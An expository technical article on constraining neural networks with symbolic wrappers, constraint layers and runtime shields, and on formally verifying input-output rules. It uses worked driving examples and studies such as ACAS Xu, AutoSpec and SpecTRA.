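# Symbolic wrappers for constraining neural networks, and what can be proved about them

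## What a symbolic wrapper is and what it can promise

A symbolic wrapper is an explicit layer of rules, bounds or human concepts around a neural network that limits what the combined system can output. Engineers use one when they can say in advance which outputs would be unacceptable in which situations. For example, a collision-avoidance system should not advise a climb into another aircraft, and a car close to an obstacle should not speed up. The network still handles the part of the task that nobody knows how to write down as rules, while a person sets the limits that the wrapper enforces. Most of the research comes from control, robotics and aviation. Guarantees of this kind are essential for certification in such fields, and deep learning systems still largely lack them, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen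 and colleagues, 2026).

### Why test accuracy does not settle the matter

A neural network is a function that takes numbers as input and returns numbers as output. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) describes the standard feedforward kind, in which the input passes through a sequence of layers. Layer *i* multiplies what it receives by a matrix of weights W_i, adds a vector of constants b_i and applies a simple nonlinear function σ_i, often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative values with zero. The layer computes z_i = σ_i(W_i z_(i−1) + b_i), where z_0 is the input x and the last z is the output y. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs on a set of examples come close to the desired ones.

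Take an invented example, small enough to work by hand. A network reads the distance d to an obstacle (in metres) and the current speed v (in metres per second), and outputs a target speed y (also in metres per second). Its owner wants the following to hold: if d ≤ 10, then 0 ≤ y ≤ 2. Suppose training has produced a network with a single ReLU:

y = ReLU(0.1d + 0.1v)

The developers test it on recorded driving. People slow down near obstacles, so v is at most 10 whenever d ≤ 10 in the recordings. The network's output at those moments is therefore at most 0.1 × 10 + 0.1 × 10 = 2, and the developers find no violation. Then a car comes within ten metres of an obstacle at v = 20, and the network outputs 3.

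The test was run correctly, but it covered only the inputs it contained. Liu and colleagues regard checking every possible input as infeasible because the set is effectively infinite. Overall accuracy is even weaker evidence about a chosen set of inputs. If 100 of 10,000 test inputs lie in the region that matters, a network can fail on all of them and still score 99 per cent. Developers can get better evidence by sampling from that region directly. If 3,000 random inputs from it produce no violation, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that violations make up fewer than about one in a thousand inputs drawn in the same way. This limits how often violations are likely to occur, but it doesn't show whether a particular input will cause one, and it no longer applies if the distribution of inputs changes.

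A higher score would not necessarily help either. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) documents that one training pipeline can produce many models that perform equally well on held-out data but behave very differently in deployment, with cases from fields including computer vision, medical imaging and genomics. In the driving example, a second network could match the first on every recording but output 1 instead of 3 at the dangerous point, and any score computed on the recordings would be the same for both.

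In *Safe Predictors for Enforcing Input-Output Specifications*, Mell, Brown and colleagues (2020) trained ordinary networks to imitate VerticalCAS, a simplified collision-avoidance system that advises pilots to climb, descend or carry on. An advisory counts as unsafe if it leads to a state from which no later advisory can prevent a near collision. One network agreed with the original system on 96.87 per cent of inputs and gave an unsafe advisory on 0.22 per cent, or about one in 450.

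### The rule

Let X be the set of all possible inputs, Y the set of all possible outputs, and F the function that the whole system computes, wrapper included. A rule names a protected region A, which is a subset of X, and an allowed output set B, which is a subset of Y. It states:

for all x in X: if x ∈ A, then F(x) ∈ B.

Mell and colleagues write their specifications in this form, and Liu and colleagues use it for the properties that verification tools check. *DeepSaDe* (2023), which presents a method for training networks under such constraints, states that whenever the input satisfies condition A, the output must satisfy condition B. In the driving example, A is the set of all pairs (d, v) with d ≤ 10, and B is the interval from 0 to 2.

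The words "for all" mean that the rule covers every input in A. It is false if even one input in A, called a counterexample, has an output outside B. For the small network above, (10, 20) is a counterexample. Finding inputs that satisfy the rule, however many, does not prove it. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that a network cannot learn such a property from data alone, because the property covers inputs that no data set contains, so someone has to specify the property explicitly.

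Robustness, the requirement that small changes to an input should change the output only slightly, has the same form. For an image classifier, A is the set of all images within a small distance ε of a given image, and B is the set of outputs in which the correct label still has the highest score. Rules can also express domain knowledge. The engineers behind ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, formulated nine properties for its networks. One is that the network will not advise "clear of conflict" if an intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft.

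A rule places no limits outside A, so the driving rule permits a target speed of 30 at d = 10.5. Also, d is a sensor reading, and if the sensor reports 40 metres when the true distance is 6, the system can obey the rule and still hit the obstacle.

### Penalties, construction and proof

Developers can apply a rule during training, in the design of the system, or after training, and the choice determines what they can then claim.

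The easiest way to impose a rule is to add a penalty to the quantity that training minimises. For each training example with d ≤ 10, the developers might add λ · max(0, y − 2), where λ sets how heavily an excess over 2 counts. This is called a soft constraint. It can be applied to almost any rule whose degree of violation can be computed, and the network needs no special architecture. But the penalty acts only on the training examples. In the driving case, every recorded example with d ≤ 10 already has y ≤ 2, so the penalty is always zero and has no effect on the weights, and the output at (10, 20) remains 3. According to *PiShield* (Stoian, Tatomir and colleagues, 2024), such methods reduce violations but do not guarantee that the rule holds. Rules are often wanted for inputs far from the training data, where, according to *HardNet* (Min and Azizan, 2024), these methods are least dependable.

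A hard constraint is one that the system cannot break. Write N for the bare network and define the combined system as follows:

F(d, v) = min(max(N(d, v), 0), 2) if d ≤ 10, and F(d, v) = N(d, v) otherwise.

Whatever number N produces when d ≤ 10, F returns a number between 0 and 2. The proof takes one line and doesn't depend on the weights. Mell and colleagues stress that this guarantee by construction holds before, during and after training, so a system that keeps learning in service never passes through an unsafe phase. Their own construction is more elaborate than a clamp. On the VerticalCAS data it reduced unsafe advisories from 0.22 per cent to zero, while accuracy fell from 96.87 to 96.69 per cent. On a second data set violations also fell to zero, and accuracy rose from 93.89 to 94.78 per cent. These results show that safety can be guaranteed with little or no loss of accuracy, but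 both data sets come from one simplified system, so they don't show that this is generally true.

One drawback of the clamp above is that it makes the target speed jump. At v = 20, the target speed is 2 when d is exactly 10 and about 3 when d is a centimetre greater. A wrapper might also limit what the network can do, since a system that outputs 1 for every input obeys the driving rule but is useless. Min and Azizan prove that their method, which appends a correcting layer to the network, can still approximate, to any desired accuracy, any function that satisfies the constraints. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but whether training finds them is an empirical question.

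Constructions also restrict the shape of the rule. Mell and colleagues need B to be convex, meaning it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Newer methods have loosened such limits. *CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) handles any number of linear inequalities whose coefficients vary with the input, and *HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to curved constraints. This extension changes the promise slightly. Under certain regularity conditions, repeated corrections bring the output within any chosen tolerance of the constraint.

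The remaining option is to leave the network as it is and prove that it obeys the rule. A verifier is a program that attempts such a proof or looks for a counterexample. For the small network, this takes only arithmetic. The output rises with both d and v, so if speeds run up to 30, the largest output in the protected region is at (10, 30), where it is 1 + 3 = 4, and the network breaks the rule. If the weight on v were 0.03 instead of 0.1, the maximum would be 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 and the network would obey the rule. This shortcut doesn't work for real networks, and the computation needed for a proof can grow very steeply with their size.

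Liu and colleagues call a verifier sound if it never accepts a false rule, and complete if it also settles every case, given enough time. Even an ideal verifier has two limits that a construction does not. Its proof covers one set of weights, so developers must prove the rule again whenever they retrain the network. And if the network breaks the rule, they get a counterexample but still have to repair the network. Researchers who checked earlier VerticalCAS networks for unsafe advisories found thousands of counterexamples, and Mell and colleagues started from that result.

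### Where the wrapper sits

The clamp acts on the output, which is the most common place. It can be part of the network during training, so that the weights adapt to it, or it can be added afterwards. PiShield, a software package for PyTorch networks, supports both uses. The user lists the requirements in a text file, one per line, and the package builds a layer that corrects any output that violates them. In one of its examples, a network detects traffic lights in camera images, and four lines of logic are enough to require that each light shows exactly one of three colours.

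A wrapper can also sit between perception and decision. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) describes networks that first predict a set of concepts chosen by people and then make the final decision from those concepts alone. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a set of benchmarks for such models, gives an example in which a detector reports dots on an image of unmarked skin, a user changes that entry to "absent", and the rest of the system uses the corrected value. Suppose the car in the driving example has a camera instead of a distance sensor. Nobody can list the pixel patterns that mean "obstacle within ten metres", but a learned detector can estimate whether there is one, and a rule can limit y whenever the detector reports one. This makes the rule much easier to write, but the guarantee now depends on the detector. If the detector misses an obstacle, the rule does not limit y, and there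 is no sign of the error.

Finally, the wrapper can be a separate program outside the network that checks each output at run time and replaces those that break a rule. This is a shield in the strict sense. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) applied the idea to systems that learn by trial and reward. Its shield uses the inputs and outputs it observes, a simplified model of the environment, and the specification. It needs no knowledge of how the learner works, but somebody must supply a model of which actions are unsafe and when. *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies* (2024) argues for this approach on practical grounds, because constraint layers require retraining the network and access to its parameters, and the owner of a proprietary system bought from someone else often has neither option.

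Min and Azizan hold that overriding a network after training often reduces its performance, because learning and enforcement are separate. The 2017 experiments don't contradict this. Their shielded systems did at least as well as the unshielded ones, but the shield was present while the systems learned.

Researchers have not settled on terms for symbolic wrappers and closely related methods. Sridhar and colleagues (2022) use "symbolic wrapper" for output bounds that they derive from a trusted model of a physical system, one region of the input space at a time. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026) uses the term "constraint layers", and *Sample-Specific Output Constraints for Neural Networks* (Brosowsky, Dünkel and colleagues, 2020) has a "constraint guard layer", which it applies to a controller that follows the vehicle ahead, among other things. "Shield" is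 the most confusing term, because PiShield uses it for a layer that may be inside the network. People who work on language models mostly say "guardrail", often for filters that come with no proof.

### Three measures for any method

The names are a poor guide, so it is better to ask what rules each method can express, who can write those rules correctly, and what can be proved.

Although the rules share a common form, methods differ in which ones they can express. "If d ≤ 10, then 0 ≤ y ≤ 2" pairs a box of inputs with an interval of outputs, and nearly every method can handle it. A more sensible rule might lower the limit as the obstacle gets closer, say y ≤ d/5, which gives 2 at ten metres and 1 at five. The set of allowed outputs then depends on the input, and many output layers that work for a fixed set do not apply. "After a full stop, wait two seconds" concerns a sequence of moments,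 so a rule about one input at a time can express it only if the input includes some record of the past. The 2017 shields use specifications written in temporal logic, a formal language for such sequences.

Notation partly determines who can write the rule. Most verifiers take their specifications in a language called VNN-LIB. Cordeiro and colleagues showed that, for a small image classifier, it needed a couple of thousand lines to express a robustness property that takes one line of mathematics. Users also had to negate each "for all" statement by hand, and the language had no formal definition they could check the result against. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) proposes a higher-level language and notes that, for now, the burden falls mostly on the end user. Ladner and colleagues report that a second version of VNN-LIB, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and supports several networks at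 once, which should remove some of these problems. The new version does not help a driver determine whether ten metres was the right number, and the person who knows is often unable to read the file.

Proofs about wrappers differ in what they cover. Brosowsky and colleagues prove their guarantee for every input and every setting of the weights, while a verifier's result applies to one trained network. The shield in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks a "violation budget", the probability of breaking the specification that is still permitted, so it limits risk but single violations can still occur. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that the network in the proof also differs from the program that runs. Verifiers work on a translated copy of the network, often with exact real numbers, while the deployed version rounds. The difference is negligible for a target speed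 near 2 metres per second, but it matters more when the rule depends on which of two nearly equal scores is higher, as it does for the aircraft advisories.

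## Describing a protected region by ranges, inequalities and data

Enforcing or proving a rule requires a description of its protected region that a program can use to test whether an input belongs to it. When the inputs are physical quantities such as distance and speed, the description can refer to them directly. In the driving example, the condition d ≤ 10 is a single comparison. Most practical descriptions combine several comparisons, and the kinds of comparison used determine the region's shape and how closely it can match the situations its author has in mind.

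### Cubes, boxes, polytopes and unions

The easiest region to produce is a cube around a data point, which is common in robustness rules. It contains every input whose variables each differ from the recorded values by at most ε, and only the choice of ε needs judgement. This works reasonably well for images, because every variable is a pixel brightness on the same scale, but physical quantities can have very different ranges. Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, study a network that steers a small glider modelled on a winged seed. The glider's pitch angle varies by less than 0.9 radians and its horizontal position by about 41 metres, so a cube with ε = 0.5 is wider than the whole range of angles but covers less than 3 per cent of the range of positions. They therefore rescaled the inputs before training.

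Cubes can also be too small to be useful. In *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) worked on a chatbot that must recognise when a user asks whether it is human. Software turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which is passed to a classifier. Small regions around recorded sentences were easy to verify but contained hardly any other real sentences, while larger ones were harder to verify. Casadio and colleagues got better results on both counts by drawing one box around a sentence and several rewordings of it, and rotating the box to fit more tightly. The tightest convex shape around the group would be more precise still, but computing it is infeasible with so many variables.

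A box gives each variable its own limits, l_i ≤ x_i ≤ u_i, and needs no data point at its centre. Anyone who knows what the variables mean can write one. For example, one of the ACAS Xu properties concerns an intruder that is far away and much slower than the aircraft itself. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues, 2025) sets the limits as a distance of at least 55,947.691 feet, an aircraft speed of at least 1,145 feet per second and an intruder speed of at most 60 feet per second. Even a description this simple can still contain mistakes. When the paper converts these limits into lists of lower and upper bounds, it puts the 60 among the lower bounds, so the box as printed contains intruders faster than 60 feet per second.

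A polytope is a region bounded by linear inequalities, which may involve several variables at once. For example, the inequality d ≤ 0.5v holds when the car, at speed v, would cover the remaining distance d in half a second or less. Whoever specifies a polytope needs to know how the variables are related as well as a limit for each. Every box is also a polytope, since each of its limits is a linear inequality in one variable.

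Regions can also have several pieces. Flinkow and colleagues give a procedure for translating a logical condition into boxes. A range on one variable becomes a box, "and" keeps the overlap of two regions, "or" joins them into a union, and "not" selects everything outside a region. The condition "d ≤ 10, or d ≤ 20 and v ≥ 15" gives a union of two boxes. A single box around both would also contain slow cars 18 metres away, which the condition excludes. A rule holds on a union exactly when it holds on every piece, so a verifier can check the boxes one by one.

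### What the simpler shape costs

Suppose the driving rule should protect d ≤ 0.5v instead of d ≤ 10, with v between 0 and 30. With v on the horizontal axis and d on the vertical axis, the region is a triangle with base 30 and height 15, so its area is 225. The smallest box around it runs from 0 to 30 in v and from 0 to 15 in d, so its area is 450 and half of it lies outside the region. A car standing still 14 metres from a wall is in the box but outside the region, so a rule that used the box would unnecessarily limit the car's target speed to 2 metres per second.

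Several boxes fit better. Divide the range of v into k equal strips and give each strip a box just high enough to contain its part of the triangle. Strip number i has width 30/k and height 15i/k, so the total area is

(30/k) · (15/k) · (1 + 2 + … + k) = 225(k + 1)/k = 225 + 225/k.

With k boxes, the excess is 225/k. Ten boxes over-cover by 22.5, or 10 per cent, and 100 boxes by 1 per cent. The single inequality d ≤ 0.5v has no excess. The author could make the boxes small enough to fit inside the triangle, but they would then leave some dangerous inputs unprotected. Researchers call boxes that contain the whole region conservative, because they err on the side of safety.

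The number of boxes grows quickly with the number of variables. Suppose the limit on d rises linearly with three quantities that each start from zero, such as the car's speed, the obstacle's approach speed and the downhill slope. Dividing each quantity into ten strips gives 10³ = 1,000 boxes, and the excess is still 10 per cent. One inequality with three coefficients describes the same region exactly.

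Over-covering can also make a proof fail. Suppose a network computes y = 2 + 0.1d − 0.05v and must satisfy y ≤ 2. In the triangle, 0.1d is never more than 0.05v, so y stays within the limit. In the enclosing box, y reaches 3.5 at d = 15 and v = 0. A verifier that receives the box will return this point as a counterexample, although it describes a stationary car, which the rule was not meant to cover.

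### Why verification tools favour boxes

Verifiers spend much of their time calculating the smallest and largest values that a linear expression can take over a region. For a box, this requires no search. *DRIP* (2022) explains that the minimum comes from substituting each variable's lower limit where its coefficient is positive and its upper limit where the coefficient is negative. For the network above, the minimum over the box is 2 + 0.1 × 0 − 0.05 × 30 = 0.5. To find the minimum over a general polytope, the verifier has to solve a separate optimisation problem, called a linear program, for each expression.

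*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) presents a procedure that starts from a box and accounts for extra inequalities one at a time. It took 0.0028 seconds per round, while a leading general solver took 2.47 seconds for bounds of similar accuracy, even when stopped after ten steps. In *Out of the Shadows* (2025), verification took 823.3 seconds on average with exact bounds for polytopes and 1.0 second with a quick approximation, and both versions verified every test case.

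Polytopes are therefore slow to handle but still usable. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), a survey, notes that many methods for computing bounds also accept them as input regions. However, Kessler and colleagues warn that not every verifier in the annual competition can handle rules like the glider's, which compare one input with a multiple of another. They used Marabou, one of the most general verifiers.

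Software can also build the boxes from the user's inequality. Given a box and one inequality, a formula from Zhou and colleagues gives the smallest box that contains every point of the original satisfying the inequality. It doesn't shrink the whole driving box, because d can reach 15 when v is 30. But if the verifier first splits the box at v = 15, the formula lowers the limit on d in the slower half from 15 to 7.5. The total area is then 337.5, the same as for two strips drawn by hand, and more splits reduce it further.

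*DRIP* describes an exact alternative for convex polytopes. Every point of the triangle is a weighted average of its three corners, so a verifier can treat the three weights as the inputs and add a first layer that converts them into d and v. The method needs a list of all the corners, and even a box in n variables has 2ⁿ of them.

### Allowing for measurement error

Because d is a sensor reading, the protected region needs a margin for error. If the distance sensor is accurate to within 1 metre, a true distance of 10 can give a reading anywhere from 9 to 11, so a rule meant for true distances up to 10 must protect readings up to 11. For a box, the author moves each limit outwards by the largest error of that variable. For an inequality a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ ≤ b with errors of at most e₁, …, eₙ, the author adds |a₁|e₁ + … + |aₙ|eₙ to the right-hand side. If the speedometer is accurate to within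 0.4 metres per second, d ≤ 0.5v becomes d ≤ 0.5v + 1 + 0.2, which increases the region's area from 225 to 261.

An output limit that depends on the input needs a margin in the opposite direction. Under the rule y ≤ d/5, a reading of 6 metres would permit a target speed of 1.2, but the true distance may be 5 metres, for which the correct limit is 1. The rule should therefore be y ≤ (d − 1)/5.

Delays can change the shape of the region as well as its size. If a reading is 0.2 seconds old, the car may have come 0.2v metres closer to a fixed obstacle, so the condition d ≤ 11 becomes d ≤ 11 + 0.2v and the region is no longer a box. These margins also assume that the stated accuracy always holds. If the sensor is accurate to 1 metre only 95 per cent of the time, some dangerous situations will still fall outside the protected region.

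### Training on a whole box

A description of the region is useful during training too. The simple penalty in the driving example had no effect because every recorded input already obeyed the rule. Flinkow and colleagues avoid this problem by searching the whole box for violations. Their training minimises

λ · (ordinary error) + (1 − λ) · (largest violation found in the box),

where λ balances the two aims. At each step, the program looks for an input in the box that breaks the rule as badly as possible, moving repeatedly in the direction that makes the violation worse, and then adjusts the weights to reduce that violation. With d ≤ 10 and speeds up to 30, the search would lead to (10, 30), the original driving network's worst violation.

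Flinkow and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits. The rule was that changing each pixel by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, should change no output by more than 0.05. An ordinary network satisfied it on only 0.49 per cent of inputs chosen by such a search. After the new training, the best network satisfied it on 92.38 per cent, while accuracy fell from 99.30 to 96.96 per cent. For the glider, one rule requires a moderate output when the craft is near its path and at a suitable pitch. Training raised compliance on inputs chosen the same way from 0 to 95.31 per cent but nearly tripled the typical prediction error. All the glider percentages are multiples of 1/64, which suggests that the test set was small. They also state that this kind of training gives almost no formal guarantee, so a verifier still has to check the result.

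The glider example also shows how fitting a rule to a box can distort it. The glider should follow the line y = −x, and "far above the line" naturally means y ≥ 2 − x. To obtain a constant limit, Flinkow and colleagues replace the x in this inequality with the horizontal position of a recorded data point. If that position is 30, the region becomes y ≥ −28. As printed, the definition doesn't keep the glider's actual x near 30, so the region includes x = 5, y = −20. At that point the glider is 15 metres below the line, but the rule still requires it to pitch down.

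### AutoSpec: boxes from labelled data

The glider has six inputs and ACAS Xu has about as many, so a person can consider each input in turn. This soon becomes impossible as the number of inputs grows. Jin, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *AutoSpec*, report that human experts could not write rules for two of their four tasks, which had 78 and 4,096 inputs. AutoSpec derives the rules from labelled data instead.

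AutoSpec first trains a decision tree, which sorts the data with a series of questions of the form "is x_p ≤ t?". The training method chooses each question to group data points with similar labels. Each route through the tree ends in a leaf, and the answers along the route set lower or upper limits on some of the variables, so every leaf corresponds to a box. AutoSpec then uses the data points in each box to determine the allowed output. For categories, it allows only the most common label. For numbers, it allows the range from one standard deviation below the mean to one above. It discards boxes without data and rules whose output range exceeds 20 per cent of the full range.

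Suppose a leaf contains four recorded driving situations with target speeds of 1.0, 1.4, 1.6 and 2.0. The mean is 1.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.36, so the rule allows speeds from 1.14 to 1.86. It forbids 1.0 and 2.0, two of the four speeds used to derive it. If the values in a leaf follow a normal distribution, about a third of them will lie outside the allowed range.

Jin and colleagues compared AutoSpec with two simpler methods. One divides every variable into ten equal bins, and the other clusters similar inputs and draws a box around each cluster. For one task, predicting the throughput of a mobile network from its last four values, they also compared it with rules written by people. In the table, precision is the percentage of covered test points whose true label obeys the rules. Recall falls when many points have no rule.

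| Task | Inputs | Method | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points on a spiral | 2 | AutoSpec | 99.26 | 100.00 |
| | | Grid | 94.94 | 98.83 |
| Network throughput | 4 | AutoSpec | 71.89 | 99.97 |
| | | Grid | 77.60 | 99.48 |
| | | People | 89.62 | 38.86 |
| Intrusion detection | 78 | AutoSpec | 99.96 | 100.00 |
| | | Clusters | 88.98 | 98.97 |
| Choosing a radio beam | 4,096 | AutoSpec | 43.22 | 100.00 |
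| | | Clusters | 38.05 | 10.65 |

The grid was better than AutoSpec on throughput, but with 78 inputs it has 10⁷⁸ cells, and Jin and colleagues stopped it after six hours without a result. They rank AutoSpec well above the human rules because they use a score that combines precision and recall. But precision and recall affect a wrapper differently. A wrong rule can force a wrong answer, while the network can still give the right answer where no rule applies. The human rules covered only about two-fifths of the throughput data, but they were wrong on roughly one in ten of the points they covered, compared with more than one in four for AutoSpec.

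AutoSpec also attaches a statistical certificate to each rule. If a rule's observed accuracy on N examples is α, its true accuracy is at least α − √(ln(1/δ)/(2N)) with probability 1 − δ. For 50,000 examples and 95 per cent confidence, the deduction is only about 0.55 percentage points. But the calculation counts errors as a share of all the data, including points outside the rule's box. If the box contains 50 of the 50,000 examples and the rule is wrong on all 50, its accuracy is still 99.9 per cent. This explains how AutoSpec's rules for the radio beam could all pass the certification test with a precision of 43 per cent. If the calculation used only the 50 examples in the box, the deduction would be about 17 percentage points. The formula also assumes that the rule was chosen before seeing the data, but AutoSpec uses the same data to choose the rules and to certify them.

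Jin and colleagues used the throughput rules to verify a small prediction network and found a real fault in it. The network predicted a steep fall after four steadily rising values.

### SpecTRA: rules from older algorithms

In many computer systems, neural networks replace algorithms that engineers designed by hand and have relied on for years. Chaudhary, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems*, use these older algorithms as a source of rules. Their program, SpecTRA, needs only records of what the algorithms did and no access to their code. One of its targets is Pensieve, a network that chooses one of six bit rates for the next four seconds of a streamed video. The two reference algorithms are one that relies mainly on how much video is already in the buffer and another that plans ahead with a predictive model. SpecTRA proceeds as follows:

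1. It collects inputs and outputs from both references. The inputs for the rules are the buffer level and the last three download times.
2. It divides the range of each input into 100 equal parts, which splits the input space into small cells, and keeps the cells that contain enough observations from both references.
3. For each cell, it pools the bit rates that either reference chose. If all six occur, it drops the cell, because the references rule nothing out there.
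4. It goes through every set of one to five bit rates. For each set, it gathers the cells whose pooled choices all belong to the set, and groups neighbouring cells into clusters.
5. It draws the tightest box around each sufficiently large cluster. The resulting rule allows the bit rates that occurred in that cluster.

The clustering is a quick substitute for finding the boxes that cover as many of the informative cells as possible with the smallest total volume, which would be too hard to do exactly. It takes less than 30 seconds and produces 30 rules for Pensieve. One rule applies when the buffer holds 4 to 5 seconds of video and the last three downloads, starting with the latest, took 2.8 to 6.6, 2.8 to 6.6 and 5.4 to 9.2 seconds. That rule allows only the two lowest bit rates, 300 and 750 kilobits per second, which makes sense because the buffer is about to run out.

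The rules are harder to read as a set because all of them apply at once, so reading one rule alone may not show which values are allowed. For example, one rule allows 300, 750 and 2850, and its box lies entirely inside the box of another rule, which allows 300, 750, 1200 and 4300. Inside the smaller box, the two rules together allow only 300 and 750.

On test data, the 30 rules covered 96 per cent of the buffer-based algorithm's decisions and 59 per cent of the predictive one's. Earlier rules written by hand covered 1 and 7 per cent. Three versions of Pensieve obeyed the new rules in 97 to 99 per cent of the test cases that the rules covered. But a verifier found counterexamples to 20, 22 or 28 of the 30 rules, depending on the version. In one counterexample for the largest version, the buffer held a single four-second piece of video and the previous download had been slow, yet the network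 chose the highest bit rate, while the buffer-based algorithm chose the lowest. Some other counterexamples may be less realistic, because the verifier could give the inputs not mentioned in the rules any combination of values within their observed ranges.

SpecTRA was less informative for Aurora, a network that adjusts how fast a computer sends data. It produced a single rule, which forbids the sending rate from staying the same anywhere in a large region. Aurora's output is a real number and will almost never be exactly zero, so the rule excludes very little. The verifier still ran out of time on all three versions of the network.

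### Rules that copy mistakes

A mined rule reflects the behavior in the data or of the reference algorithm, including any mistakes. If the recorded drivers regularly passed obstacles too fast, AutoSpec would derive a limit that is too high. Jin and colleagues accept that noisy or biased data can produce false rules, but reply that experts also write incorrect and incomplete ones. They propose keeping only the mined rules that score well in evaluation. This would remove rules that fit the data badly, but it wouldn't detect a mistake that runs through all the recordings, because the evaluation data would contain it too.

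Chaudhary and colleagues use at least two reference algorithms so that the rules don't reproduce the weaknesses of a single one. Since SpecTRA pools the outputs, a bad decision by one reference adds to what a rule allows but doesn't exclude another's better decision. Any weakness the references share still enters the rule. The boxes add further errors because the tightest box around a cluster can include cells in which the references behaved differently. As a result, the references sometimes break the rules derived from them. In the test cases that the rules covered, the predictive video algorithm broke them 13 per cent of the time, and the two references for Aurora about 20 per cent.

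Another difficulty is that engineers adopt a network because it outperforms the older algorithms, possibly by making choices that neither of them made. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore describe their rules as "guidance rather than strict requirements". A wrapper enforces every rule strictly, so someone who knows the subject should review mined rules first. This is feasible for 30 rules with four ranges each, but much less so for AutoSpec's radio-beam rules, which come from a tree up to 70 questions deep over 4,096 inputs.

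## Describing a protected region in human concepts

A grey camera image of 64 by 64 pixels has 4,096 inputs, as many as the radio-beam task. A bigger problem than the number of inputs is that no single pixel determines whether the image shows a stop sign. If the sign moves slightly to the left, some pixels switch between black and white. A box that contains both images must allow those pixels any value from 0 to 1. A box that also covers the sign's other positions, sizes and angles contains almost every picture, with or without a sign.

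A concept predicate is a statement in human terms, such as "there is a stop sign", that a learned component has to classify as true or false. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) point out in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* that anyone who could define stop signs in terms of pixels would not need machine learning to detect them.

### A second network inside the rule

Xie and colleagues train a second network, g, to recognise stop signs and write the rule for the driving network f as follows:

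if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate".

This rule has the usual form, where the protected region A is the set of images for which g outputs "yes" and the only allowed output is "decelerate". Writing it takes one line of logic and enough labelled photographs to train g. Xie and colleagues advise training g on different data from f, and preferably with a different architecture, so that the two networks don't share systematic errors. They also suggest that regulators or testing bodies, such as Germany's TÜV, could supply reference networks.

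To check the rule, the verifier describes every neuron in both networks by an equation and gives both networks the same input. It adds the conditions "g outputs yes" and "f does not decelerate", then uses a solver to look for an image that satisfies all the equations and conditions. The rule holds if there is no such image, and any image that the solver finds is a counterexample.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the input is two numbers between 0 and 1 instead of an image, with r the amount of red and w the amount of white lettering. The detector outputs "yes" if r + w ≥ 1.3. The driving network sets a target speed of y = ReLU(10 − 8r − 4w) metres per second, and the rule requires y ≤ 2 whenever the detector outputs "yes". The solver finds that r = 0.3, w = 1 breaks the rule, with a speed of 3.6. If retraining changes the weight on w from 4 to 6, the highest speed in the protected region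 is 1.6, at the same point, and the rule holds. But for a faded sign with r = w = 0.5, the detector's sum is 1.0, so it outputs "no" and the car drives past at 3 metres per second. The proof is still correct, because the faded sign lies outside the region it covers.

Xie and colleagues implemented the method on top of Marabou, the verifier used for the glider, and ran 2,200 tasks on handwritten digits and ten classes of German traffic sign. The networks were tiny. The rule closest to the stop-sign example was that whenever the judging network recognises a certain class, the classifier must output that class. In the traffic-sign tests of this rule, the images had 16 by 16 pixels, the classifier had three hidden layers of 12 neurons, and the judging network had three layers of five. All the traffic-sign classifiers satisfied the rule. For digits, the verifier found a counterexample in every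 case except one, which reached the half-hour time limit. Xie and colleagues believe that the low resolution explains the success on traffic signs. A proof like this also succeeds if the judging network never recognises the class, so developers need to measure that network's accuracy separately.

Most of the tasks (2,000) tested a rule that applies only to realistic images. The second network was an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input but does this poorly for images unlike its training data. The rule required the classifier to be confident whenever the reproduction error was small. Every classifier broke this rule, but the counterexamples for digits were informative because they looked like digits. When Xie and colleagues removed the autoencoder from the rule, the counterexamples were often random noise, and none resembled the original data.

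### Rules written in words

Training a judge for every concept takes a lot of labelled data. In *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) instead use CLIP, a model already trained on a very large collection of captioned images. CLIP converts an image or a text into a list of 512 numbers, called a vector, and its training makes the vectors of matching images and captions point in similar directions. Mangal and colleagues represent the concept "metallic" by averaging the vectors of captions such as "a photo of a metallic object". They measure the strength of the concept in an image by the cosine of the angle between the image's vector and this average, which is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

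The specification language Con_spec is used to compare how strongly concepts are present in an image. For example, one rule requires that if the network outputs "truck", then wheels > ears, meaning that wheels are more strongly present than ears. Equivalently, the protected region is the set of images in which ears are at least as strongly present as wheels, and the network must not output "truck" for any of them.

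Checking this directly would mean analysing both CLIP and the whole network under test, which are far too large. Mangal and colleagues instead analyse only the last layer of the network, a classifier called ResNet18. This layer computes the class scores from a vector u of 512 numbers. They fit a matrix M and a vector d so that Mu + d comes as close as possible to CLIP's vector for the same image. The strengths of wheels and ears can then be calculated from u. Both strengths are cosines with the length of Mu + d in the denominator, which cancels when they are compared, so the comparison is a linear inequality. The verifier solves a linear program to look for a u in a given box for which "truck" has the highest score but wheels are no stronger than ears. This takes a few seconds at most.

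Mangal and colleagues used RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 images in ten classes, labelled for 18 attributes. They counted an attribute as relevant to a class if more than 70 per cent of the class's training images had it. Pairing each relevant attribute with each irrelevant one gave 522 comparisons, 72 of them for trucks. On test images of trucks, the expected comparisons held consistently, except for those involving text. They then tried to prove the comparisons that held on over 95 per cent of the training images.

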